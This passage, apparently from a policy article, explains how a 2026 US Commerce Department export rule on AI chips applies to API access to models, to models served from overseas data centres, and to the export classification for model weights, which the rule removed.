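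The rule doesn't appear to cover ordinary access to a model through an API. It regulates computing power, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its stated aim as making it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. A company that sends prompts to Claude is buying the model's output, usually from servers in the United States whose chips were never exported.

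The answer could be different for a model that runs in an overseas data centre. If enough of the data centre's capacity went to answering Chinese companies' prompts, the Bureau might decide that it was providing them with computing power. The operator would then need to know who the model provider's customers were, but the provider might know only the name of a router. The Bureau could clarify this after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

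The same rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and which was never enforced. Officials may therefore have to send another private letter if they want to restrict another model. In June, Mayer Brown suggested instead publishing technical thresholds under a temporary category that the Bureau keeps for new technologies. Every developer could then check before a release whether its model needed a licence, and Anthropic would have had longer than the 90 minutes it got to work out who its users were.
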